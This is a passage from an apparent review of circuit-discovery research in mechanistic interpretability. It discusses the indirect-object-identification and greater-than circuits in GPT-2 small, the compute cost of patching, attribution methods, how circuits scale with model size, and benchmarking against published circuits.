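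Then they deliberately searched for damaging sets, adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The worst set they found gave a gap of 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. (The match with the circuit's 87 per cent recovery is a coincidence.) The 26-head circuit did no better than the naive one on this search. The sets mixed heads from several classes: one combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing in these cases. The full model can therefore behave very differently from the circuit after the same damage, even though the two agree closely when intact.

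In the minimality test, removing each head changed the circuit's logit difference by at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference, once some set of other heads had been removed. For a few heads, the change was barely above 1 per cent. For example, removing backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 when the name movers and negative heads were already gone.

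Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds "Mary" by detecting that "John" is a repeat, repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. They tested this with the extra sentence about Mary, which raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent and cut the mean logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23. This supports the duplicate-detection account, although they admit that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit. But the model still gets most of these prompts right, and the simple procedure can't explain how, because it gives no answer when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their analysis doesn't cover. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*,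 later found that the isolated circuit outperforms the full model on such prompts, because the ablation leaves the second "John" as the only name that can trigger the duplicate detectors.

The model's performance depends on which names are used, and the circuit doesn't explain why, since a procedure that drops the repeated name would treat all names alike. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on all of the roughly 9 million sentences that one ordering of the original templates allows. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.35 per cent of them. When Lisa was the giver and Katie the recipient, the average logit difference was only 0.02.

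Wang and colleagues list three parts of the computation they don't understand: the MLP blocks, the layer norms, and why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. The MLP blocks are a large omission. They left all 12 running in every test of the circuit, so the 87 per cent is the result for 26 heads plus every MLP block. Ablating the first block alone made the model prefer the wrong name. Ablating any other single block did little, but ablating the other 11 together brought the logit difference down to -1.1.

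### How the start year reaches the MLP blocks

Hanna and colleagues included MLP blocks in their search from the beginning. They patched in values from prompts whose start year ends in "01" and looked for components where this lowered the probability difference.

They too worked backwards from the logits, and found that MLP blocks 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effect on them. Since MLP blocks can't use information from other positions, some attention head has to move information about "32" to the position of the final "17".

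Hanna and colleagues traced the inputs to each block. MLP 11 relies mainly on the three MLP blocks before it, and MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 relies on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 relies on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) retested these links by a different method and confirmed that MLP 8 is the largest contributor to MLP 9. Most of the other links ranked lower once the comparison included components in layer 0.

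At the last position, the seven heads attend to the start year, "32". Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the heads write there. This method multiplies a component's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final stream into logits, which shows which tokens the output would favour if it went straight to the answer. For these heads, the top token in the whole vocabulary was the start year itself, which is a wrong answer. Their output is useful because it gives the MLP blocks the year that the answer must exceed.

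Hanna and colleagues later extended the circuit back to the input. At the start-year token, MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 prepare the values that the seven heads carry forward. This longer circuit kept 98.3 per cent of the shorter one's performance. They left the seven heads' queries intact in this test and did not trace what makes those heads attend to the start year.

### How the MLP blocks raise later years

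The logit lens also shows that the four MLP blocks have different roles. To see how each block affects the logits, Hanna and colleagues then patched its direct route to them separately from its indirect routes through later blocks.

| Block | What the logit lens shows | Performance lost, direct route | Performance lost, indirect routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | A pattern around the start year, with no greater-than cutoff | 14% | 39% |
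| MLP 9 | Raises years above the start year | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | Raises years above the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year | not given | none possible |

MLP 8 mostly prepares information for the other MLPs, while MLP 10 mostly affects the answer directly. MLP 11 seems to limit how long the event lasts. Consistent with this, the intact model's probabilities jump just after the start year and fall again 15 to 20 years later, probably because wars and pilgrimages in its training text rarely lasted longer.

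To test the circuit as a whole, Hanna and colleagues gave the real start year only to the connections inside it and "01" to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, about 89 per cent of the intact model's 81.7 per cent. The jump in probability at the start year was 8 per cent, slightly larger than the intact model's 6 per cent. In the reverse test, they gave "01" to the circuit and the real year to everything else. The probability difference was then -36.6 per cent, so the model put more probability on invalid endings than on valid ones. This makes sense if the circuit, given "01", favours the years soon after 01, since most of those are too early for the real start year.

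The reverse test shows that the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit. But scoring 89 per cent against the IOI circuit's 87 per cent doesn't mean this circuit is better, because the two were tested differently. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, while Hanna and colleagues replaced individual connections with the values for a specific wrong year, so even the MLP blocks in the circuit received partly misleading input.

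### Neurons and the order of the years

Hanna and colleagues also studied the 3,072 individual neurons in MLP 10. They patched each neuron's direct path to the logits and found that most had almost no effect. They then examined the outputs of the important ones.

No single neuron can compute greater-than. Each neuron writes a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the possible endings, and its activation only makes that pattern stronger or weaker. But the correct pattern changes shape with the prompt, because the jump from decreases to increases must come after 20 for one prompt and after 60 for another.

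Several neurons together can produce the right shape. In an invented example, neuron A lowers all endings up to 40 when the start year is at least 40, and neuron B lowers all endings up to 60 when the start year is at least 60. For a start year of 45, only A is active, so the endings up to 40 go down. For 65, both are active, so all endings up to 60 go down. With enough such neurons, the cutoff would follow the start year closely.

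The real neurons are less tidy, since the fourth most important one raises the scores of later years whatever the start year, while the tenth lowers the scores of all endings when the start year is in about the last decade of the century. But the sum of the top ten gives a rough greater-than pattern, and the sum of the top 100 or 200 gives a sharper one. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reanalysed the task with features instead of neurons and again found that MLP 10 was important and got its information from head 9.1.

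How the neurons use the start year remains unclear. Hanna and colleagues compressed the input of the MLP blocks to two dimensions and found the start years laid out in order, which looked like a natural basis for comparing numbers. But the model apparently doesn't depend much on this layout. Removing those dimensions hardly changed performance, and erasing all information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output reduced the probability difference only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent.

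### Where the greater-than circuit works and where it misfires

Hanna and colleagues then ran the circuit on other prompts, again cutting every connection outside it. In the table, YY stands for two digits that vary from prompt to prompt.

| Prompt | What the model does | Role of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Favours larger numbers, correctly | Recovers 98.8% of performance |
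| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | Favours larger numbers, correctly | Recovers 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Favours larger numbers, correctly | Recovers 67.8% |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | Repeats YY, wrongly | The model uses other components |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Favours larger numbers, wrongly | Accounts for over 90% of the behaviour |
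| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Favours larger numbers, wrongly | Accounts for over 90% of the behaviour |

For the rising list, the model uses the whole circuit plus MLP 7 and two more heads, which brought the recovery to 90.3 per cent. The model failed on two other kinds of list. Given a falling list, it spread its predictions about evenly above and below the last number. Given "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", where the pattern calls for "05", it often predicted one more than the last number. It also used different components for these two kinds of list.

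The last two rows of the table are the most informative because the same circuit produces the wrong answers there. Patching parts of it improves the model's performance on these prompts. The wording seems to activate a mechanism for producing larger numbers, whether or not they are correct.

Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorised answers and general mathematical ability, though their experiments couldn't settle exactly where. It works for prices as well as years, so it is more than a list of remembered dates. But the MLP blocks could work as a lookup table, in which each start year retrieves the numbers that the model has learned to treat as larger. The model's failure on "smaller than" prompts counts against a general grasp of numbers, as does the small effect of removing the ordered layout of years.

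### Moving a name and computing a year

Attention heads move information between positions in both circuits. In IOI, this is nearly enough to produce the answer, because the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy her name. In greater-than, copying "32" would give a wrong answer, so the MLP blocks have to turn that number into a preference for all larger ones.

Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers chose to examine. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads and left the MLP blocks as they were, although the model can't do IOI without those blocks. Hanna and colleagues concentrated on MLP blocks and said much less about how the heads come to attend to the start year, so their work doesn't show that attention in greater-than is simple.

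The circuits also overlap. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads in IOI, and both help carry the start year in greater-than. The greater-than prompt has the form that induction heads respond to, because it contains "17" followed later by "32" and ends with "17" again. An induction head at the final "17" would attend to "32" because "32" came after the first "17". This suggests that the two heads do the same general job in both tasks, and that the later parts of each circuit use the result differently, as a pointer to a name in IOI and as the number to exceed in greater-than.

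## Why the models are small

Researchers traced both of these circuits in GPT-2 small, although far larger language models already existed. The usual reason is feasibility. Exact patching takes at least one run of the model for every component or connection on every prompt, so it is practical only when there are few of them to patch and each run takes little compute. The argument's other premise is that small models can perform only simple tasks. If both premises hold, choosing a small model largely means choosing a simple task.

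Hanna and colleagues call GPT-2's size "ideal for low-level study", especially with methods as demanding as path patching. They also note that GPT-2 is less capable than larger models, so they designed the greater-than task to be simple and still bring out some mathematical behaviour in it.

### What exact patching costs

Hanna and colleagues began their search by patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks along its direct path to the logits. They measured the model's overall performance on 10,000 prompts but used only 490 for this search "for computational reasons". One sweep over the 156 components took 76,440 patched runs (156 × 490), plus the runs that save the original and counterfactual activations. Using all 10,000 prompts would have taken 1.56 million patched runs. They then ran more sweeps to find what feeds each of the four late MLP blocks.

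Testing connections takes many more runs. GPT-2 small is usually counted as having 32,491 connections, a total that follows from its architecture. A head can take input from the token's original vector and from the 13 components (12 heads and an MLP block) in each earlier layer. With layers numbered from 0, a head in layer l has 1 + 13l possible sources, which adds up to 870 over the 12 layers, counting one head per layer. An MLP block can also take input from the 12 heads in its own layer.

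- Connections into heads: 870 × 12 heads × 3 inputs = 31,320
- Connections into MLP blocks: 870 + 12 × 12 = 1,014
- Connections into the logits: 1 + 12 × 13 = 157

Other ways of counting connections give very different totals. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) treats all the attention inputs of a layer as one, which gives 2,041 connections (870 + 1,014 + 157). *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts each connection once per token position, which gives about 593,000 for an IOI prompt.

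| What researchers test in GPT-2 small | Number of cases | Runs on 490 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Each head and MLP block | 156 | 76,440 |
| Each connection | 32,491 | 15.9 million |
| Each MLP neuron | 36,864 | 18.1 million |
| Each subset of the 26 IOI heads | 67.1 million | 65.8 billion |

The last row is the full completeness test, with two runs per subset and prompt. The number of runs depends on the circuit's size, so it would be the same for a 26-head circuit in a model of any size. Senthil Kumar points out that a circuit of 13 connections has only 8,192 subsets, while one of 400 has 2^400.

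The other rows are more feasible than they look, because running GPT-2 small on a short prompt takes very little compute. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a program that works back from the output and patches connections one by one. According to *Information Flow Routes* (2024), ACDC takes 8 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) to find an IOI circuit from 50 examples. The compute required was one reason Hanna and colleagues used fewer prompts, but it hardly rules out exact patching in GPT-2 small today.

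The computation required rises quickly with model size. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers of 20 heads and, counted the same way as above, about 811,000 connections, 25 times as many as GPT-2 small. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC needed about 5 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to find the circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large.

How much more computing a larger model needs depends on what the researcher patches. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models of 2 to 4 billion weights that have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Gemma 2 2B, with the fewest heads and blocks, has only 1.5 times as many as GPT-2 small, and Qwen3-4B, with the most, has 7.6 times as many. If the computing per run grows in proportion to the number of weights, a sweep of Qwen3-4B's heads and blocks takes roughly 250 times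 as much computing as a sweep of GPT-2 small's. That is still practical for a well-equipped group. But with three inputs per head, Qwen3-4B has about 2 million connections, and a sweep of those would take about 2,000 times as much computing as a sweep of GPT-2 small's connections.

Memory also limits model size, because patching requires storing the model's activations on both prompts. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) processed one prompt at a time for this reason, even with GPT-2 medium on GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory.

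The first premise therefore holds for connections and neurons, but much less so for whole components such as attention heads and MLP blocks. Exact sweeps over these components, the starting point for the greater-than analysis, are possible in models much larger than GPT-2 small.

### How the model limits the task

The second premise has good support, because patching cannot explain how a model produces a correct answer if it never produces one. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) show where this limit falls for one task in *Failure by Interference*. They gave seven models a line of Python code such as "print(str(str(454" and tested whether the next token closed all the open brackets. The task had four levels of difficulty, from one closing bracket to four, and each model's vocabulary has a single token for each. All seven models were at least 99 per cent accurate when the answer was one or two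 brackets, but their accuracy differed widely for three and four.

| Model | Weights | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 7 billion | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 7 billion | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 6.9 billion | 100% | 83% |

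Rai and colleagues did not look for circuits where a model scored zero, which ruled out every GPT-2 model on the four-bracket version. They report four-bracket circuits only for CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The GPT-2 models also scored 0 per cent on HumanEval, a standard test of writing short programs, so studying how a model writes a working program requires a different one.

But size is only a rough guide to ability. GPT-2 XL, the largest of the GPT-2 models, was the only one of them that failed completely on three brackets. Llama2-7b did almost as badly as the GPT-2 models on four brackets, while CodeLlama-7b, which has the same number of weights but more training on code, did well.

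A score of zero doesn't prove that a model lacks the components it needs. When Rai and colleagues amplified the output of ten selected heads in GPT-2 XL, its accuracy on three and four brackets rose from 0 to about 100 per cent. They conclude that unreliable components had outweighed reliable ones, though they caution that their artificial prompts may exaggerate the improvement. GPT-2 XL could apparently do much of the computation, but it had produced no correct answers for standard circuit discovery to work from.

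Small models cannot do hard tasks, which explains why studies of GPT-2 small use simple ones. Larger models can do both, so limited ability does not explain why studies of them also use simple tasks.

### What attribution saves and what it misses

Attribution methods eliminate most of the computation. Edge attribution patching needs three passes per prompt, so 490 prompts take 1,470 passes instead of 15.9 million patched runs. In *Query Circuits*, attribution took less than 10 seconds on the prompt that took ACDC 5 hours.

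The estimates can be poor on tasks other than IOI too. On the bracket task, Rai and colleagues first tried edge attribution patching and found no circuits with reasonable faithfulness. They went back to exact patching, but patched only attention heads and left every MLP neuron running because, they say, searching for both would have taken too much compute. Their circuits therefore don't show which MLP neurons the task needs.

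Different approximations can also give different circuits. Li and Subramani compared two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, on six tasks in five models. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a different rule for passing importance back through the layers. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared only 23 per cent of the components that appeared in either, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, and at most one of the two methods can closely match what exact patching would find.

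The trade-off is sharper for features. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) say that the very large number of features pushes the computation needed for intervention methods "beyond practical limits". Their alternative, CircuitLasso, records activations during ordinary runs and uses regression to find which features predict which later ones. It needs no patching or gradients, but it measures statistical dependence, and they do not present it as a way to recover the exact causal effect of each connection.

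### Accelerated path patching

Another approach keeps exact patching but applies it to fewer heads. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) does this with accelerated path patching, which borrows from pruning, a family of methods that shrink a model by deleting parts that seem unimportant.

Every attention head is first scored in two ways. An existing pruning method uses the size of a head's weights and activations, which gives higher scores to heads that are active on any text. A new version of that method uses the difference between a head's activations on the original and counterfactual prompts, which favours heads that respond to the information the task depends on. Path patching is then run only on the heads selected by either score.

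They tested this on IOI, greater-than and three other simple tasks in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Large, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The first stage removed 56 per cent of the heads on average, and the whole procedure needed 60 to 93 per cent less computation than ordinary path patching. Computation fell by more than the share of heads removed because path patching repeats its search for every head it adds to the circuit.

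The faster search found a somewhat different circuit from ordinary path patching, especially in the largest model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it recovered 86 per cent of the heads that path patching had found, and 95 per cent of the heads it returned were among them. In Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered 74 per cent of the path-patching heads on IOI and 68 per cent on greater-than, but only 54 and 37 per cent of the heads it returned were among them. The search can't restore a head that its first stage removes by mistake.

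Ordinary path patching did not do very well on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B either. In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 21 heads, about 15 per cent of the total, restored 97 per cent of the logit difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, about the same share (121 heads) restored only 61 per cent, and 221 heads restored only 73 per cent. The two models gave similar results on greater-than, where 8 heads restored 80 per cent in GPT-2 small and 34 heads restored 79 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

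Andersen and colleagues say that the compute needed for path patching in the 7-billion-weight model limited how many settings they could try, so better circuits may exist. They also patched only heads, not MLP blocks, and did not study what the heads in the circuits do.

### The cost in human work

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find which heads mattered for IOI. To work out what those heads do, they had to look at where each one attends, guess its function, and devise an experiment that could prove the guess wrong, such as the copying test for name movers. They ran out of time for some of these checks, which a faster GPU would not have sped up much.

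This work grows with the number of components in the circuit and the variety of their roles, and only indirectly with the size of the model. If each of the 121 heads in the Qwen2.5-7B circuit took as much work to analyse as each of the 26 in the GPT-2 small circuit, the job would be almost five times as large and would still leave 39 per cent of the logit difference unexplained. Rai and colleagues avoided a full analysis of the bracket task partly because it would be "highly labor-intensive". They studied only components that affect the logits directly, so they learned little about how those components get their information.

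Approximations that save compute can add to the human work, because they tend to return longer lists of components. Senthil Kumar compared the published IOI circuit with one found by attribution, which contained 61 heads, 36 of them with no documented role. Someone would have to investigate each of those 36 to learn whether it does something Wang and colleagues missed or was included by mistake.

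Automation may change this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats automated interpretation as one of six main research directions, and researchers already use AI agents for parts of the work. But when Wang and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues chose GPT-2 small, people had to explain the circuits themselves, and having a circuit small enough for a few people to study probably mattered more to them than saving computing time.

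### Whether larger models have harder circuits

Researchers also prefer small models because they assume that larger models spread each task over more components. Venkatesh (2026) tested this assumption in *Architecture, Not Scale* on six models from two families. The three Pythia models have standard attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. The three Qwen2.5 models have grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but several heads share keys and values, which saves memory.

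Venkatesh used three tasks: IOI, continuing a repeated pattern in random tokens (induction), and completing facts such as "The capital of France is". Venkatesh measured concentration by counting how many heads had to be removed, starting with the most important, to cut performance by 80 per cent, and took a low number to mean a concentrated circuit.

| Model | Attention | IOI | Induction | Facts |
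|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last column covers only facts that all three models in a family knew. Neither family shows a steady rise with size, and the two families differ far more from each other than models in the same family do. Venkatesh concludes that the type of attention matters more than scale, and that many large models may be easier to study than researchers assume, since most now use some form of shared keys and values.

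The absence of a steady rise is a useful result, but the explanation is much less secure. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training method, so the study can't isolate the effect of attention. The counts aren't equivalent either, because at least some of the Qwen ablations removed a shared set of keys and values, which disables all six or seven heads that use it. A score of 1 for Qwen and 5 for Pythia could therefore represent similar amounts of damage. The paper's table also gives one ablation for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, while its text gives eight.

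Another problem with the IOI results is that the models were barely doing the task. The Pythia models' average logit differences were between 0.29 and 0.55, so the right name was only 1.3 to 1.7 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with about 35 times for GPT-2 small on Wang and colleagues' prompts. A small change in the logits is enough to remove 80 per cent of such a small preference.

The measure also shows only that a head is necessary. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both IOI and facts was in layer 0, where heads read only the original token vectors. Removing such a head may damage nearly everything the model does. Venkatesh found that removing a random middle-layer head did no harm, but this doesn't show whether the layer-0 heads are specific to the task. Removing one head is enough to break IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, yet Andersen and colleagues found that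 121 heads together can't fully reproduce it in the same model. An explanation has to cover the heads that produce the answer, and there may be many of them even when removing just one prevents it.

The bracket study gives better evidence on size because Rai and colleagues measured how many heads were needed to reproduce the model's behaviour. The table shows the number of heads, counted separately at each token position, in circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9.

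| Model | Two brackets | Three brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 1,264 |
| GPT-2 medium | 11 | 3,454 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4,902 | 6,748 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8,179 | None sought |
| Llama2-7b | 24 | 50 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 23 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 5 | 146 |

Within the GPT-2 family, larger models had larger circuits. On the three-bracket version of the task, circuit size grew roughly in proportion to the number of heads in the model. But on the same version, the 7-billion-weight models from other families had far smaller circuits than any GPT-2 model. One of them, Pythia-6.9b, has standard attention, so a small circuit does not require grouped attention. The circuits may be smaller because these models do the task more reliably and don't need to combine as many weak contributions. All the MLP blocks stayed active in these tests, so the true circuits are larger than the table shows.

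Training can also shrink a circuit without shrinking the model. Senthil Kumar repeatedly removed a model's least important connections and trained a small set of additional weights to restore its original output using the connections that remained. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, this produced a smaller circuit than EAP-IG found in the unaltered model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Nineteen of these circuits were small enough to test every subset. But each circuit is in an altered model, which may not work the same way as the original.

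Larger models make each experiment more expensive, but their circuits aren't reliably larger. Model size also doesn't force researchers to use simple tasks. Andersen and colleagues, Venkatesh and Senthil Kumar all used models with at least 4 billion weights to test IOI, a task that GPT-2 small can already do.

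## Why researchers reuse tasks that are already described

When researchers run IOI on a model with billions of weights, they are often testing a method and have little interest in IOI itself. Andersen and colleagues, for example, used it to find out whether their faster search returns the same heads as ordinary path patching. For this purpose, a task that someone has already analysed has an advantage over a new one. The argument for reusing it has four parts:

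- Researchers can tell whether a new method gives right answers only by trying it where they already know the answer.
- A model trained on ordinary text comes without a known answer.
- A circuit that people have worked out by hand and published is the nearest substitute.
- If every group uses the same tasks, readers can compare the methods.

Few people would dispute that researchers need known answers, or that ordinary models lack them. The other two steps are open to doubt, because a published circuit may be incomplete or wrong, and researchers may tune their methods to a handful of shared tasks.

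### Rediscovering published circuits

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* established the practice of reusing already described tasks in 2023. Its program, ACDC, works back from the output and measures how far patching each connection moves the model's output probabilities away from the original ones. If the shift grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes that connection.

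The paper validated ACDC by reproducing earlier results. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 belonged to the circuit researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

The paper also scored this kind of comparison. With a looser threshold, ACDC returns more connections, so it recovers more of the published circuit but also includes more connections from outside it. Plotting the share of circuit connections returned against the share of outside connections returned gives a curve. The area under the curve is 1 if a method ranks every connection in the published circuit above all the others, and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random. On both IOI and greater-than, ACDC scored higher than two older methods that the paper adapted for the purpose.

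Later work follows the same pattern. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, say that they chose IOI and greater-than "for fair comparison" with earlier studies. Their method mixes noise into the output of every attention head:

noisy output = λ × original output + (1 − λ) × noise

Each head has its own λ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the λ values together to add noise to as much of the model as possible while keeping its predictions close to the original ones. The heads with the highest λ at the end form the circuit. The search doesn't require counterfactual prompts, and it evaluates the heads jointly, whereas patching usually tests them one at a time.

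IBCircuit recovered the published IOI circuit better than the methods it was compared with, but it did worse than ACDC on greater-than. Bian and colleagues suggest that greater-than may be harder to learn from because it has many right answers. They also applied the method to connections and scored the resulting circuits by performance, without comparing them to a published circuit. On that test, IBCircuit did better than ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) on both tasks. To show that the method scales, they tested it on GPT-2 XL, which has 2.2 million connections by their count, but still used the IOI task.

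In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the IOI circuit to validate a different kind of method, spectral circuit analysis. The method takes 100 examples of a task and five paraphrases of each. For each paraphrase, it computes the gradient of the model's error, which is how the error would respond to small changes in the model's weights, and then averages the five gradients for each example. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the main directions that these gradients share, separately for the attention heads and the MLP block of each layer. A head ranks highly if it accounts for a large share of those directions and if the gradients in its layer agree from one example to the next.

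On IOI, the ten heads this method ranked highest all belong to the 26-head circuit. Zhang and colleagues also scored the whole ranking of 144 heads by average precision, which is high when the published heads come near the top. Their method scored 0.694, while EAP and its variants, which need counterfactual prompts, scored between 0.86 and 0.89. A random ranking would score about 0.18.

They then compared twelve tasks to see which heads serve many of them and which serve only one. Seven heads were specific to IOI, and six of these are in the published circuit. Zhang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this is "the strongest external validation available" for methods of this type. Seven heads picked at random would include only one or two from the circuit, so the method does detect heads that matter for IOI. The seventh head, 8.3, is in the same layer as two S-inhibition heads. The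 comparison can't show whether the method included it by mistake or Wang and colleagues missed it, and an overlap score counts it as an error in both cases.

### When the published circuit is the problem

The same difficulty can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose a model uses 30 heads for a task, and the published circuit lists 26, of which 24 are right and 2 are wrong. A perfect method returns the 30 true heads, but it recovers only 24 of the 26 published heads (92 per cent), and 6 of its 30 heads (20 per cent) count as errors. A worse method that returns exactly the 26 published heads gets a perfect score.

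*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that the published circuits probably include unnecessary connections and leave out more important ones, which limits what its own comparisons can show. Its reference circuit for IOI has 1,041 connections, so there are many opportunities for both kinds of error. Later evidence that the IOI circuit is incomplete supports the warning.

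Overlap also gives every part of a circuit equal weight. When Hanna and colleagues compared attribution methods, they found that EAP's circuits were not always faithful, even though they shared many components with circuits found by hand. Such a circuit can fail because it lacks a single indispensable connection. One task tested subject–verb agreement, where the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". EAP's circuits for this task were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 connections. The other methods avoided the problem by giving a high score to the connection from the input to the first MLP block. Hanna and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness directly, even when overlap is high.

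A published circuit helps researchers identify what kind of mistake a method makes. When ACDC measured logit difference, it missed IOI's negative name movers. Researchers could not have detected this from performance alone, since a circuit without those heads has a larger logit difference, but they could see the omission because Wang and colleagues had already described the heads. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues could use the published labels to trace most of their method's lower average precision to induction and duplicate-token heads, which it ranks too low.

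Researchers can also compare methods without a published circuit. For a task of continuing repeated patterns, the ACDC paper measured how closely circuits of different sizes matched the full model's output. It also ran the methods on networks with reset weights, which have no trained ability to find. The two older methods could still produce circuits that looked good on these networks, especially with zero ablation, which suggests they are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. Neither check shows whether a circuit has left something out. Hanna and colleagues point out that overlap with a published circuit would measure this if that circuit were complete, but they would prefer a test that doesn't depend on one.

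### A benchmark with familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Sharing a task does not make results comparable if each group chooses its own prompts, ablation method and score. Mueller and colleagues created MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to standardize all three. They chose two of its four tasks because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers had not.

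| Task | Status | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Well studied | 40,000 |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits | Well studied | About 75,000 |
| Multiple-choice questions about an object's colour | Little studied | 260 |
| ARC, school science questions with four options | Little studied | 7,500 |

Mueller and colleagues included the less familiar tasks because repeated work on the same ones can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", where methods improve on a small range of prompts and perhaps nowhere else. They also keep one set of test prompts private. For IOI, the names and objects in this set don't appear in the public test or training prompts. Researchers submit their circuits, and the benchmark's own system scores them.

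The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit. It tests GPT-2 small only on IOI because that model can't do the other tasks.

One part of the benchmark compares methods of finding circuits. A method may do well at one circuit size and badly at another, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the connections, the two scores are:

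- Circuit performance ratio (CPR) = the area under f(k), where higher is better
- Circuit-model distance (CMD) = the area between f(k) and 1, where 0 is best

For example, suppose faithfulness is 0.6 for every circuit up to half the size of the model and 1.2 for every larger one. CPR is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.9, and CMD is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

These scores give little weight to circuits small enough to explain. Researchers usually aim for circuits with 1 or 2 per cent of the connections, but circuits with more than 10 per cent make up 90 per cent of the range, so they dominate both areas.

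The results below show CMD for three methods of choosing connections and for a random choice.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the most popular test in the field, the three methods score almost the same. On the same task in Qwen, their scores differ widely, and exact patching drops from first place to last. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may rank low there because it is so slow that they gave it fewer examples. They also note that it tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many are missing at once. A researcher who tested only on GPT-2 small would not have seen the difference. EAP-IG did best on average across the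 benchmark, but it did worse than plain EAP on the colour questions in Qwen.

The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores one step of a proposed algorithm. One such step is "carry the one" in addition. A researcher runs the model on "17 + 25", but replaces the activations thought to hold the carry with their values from "30 + 47", where there is nothing to carry. If those activations hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best results came from distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from examples of the step. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular way of finding features without such examples, were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's vectors.

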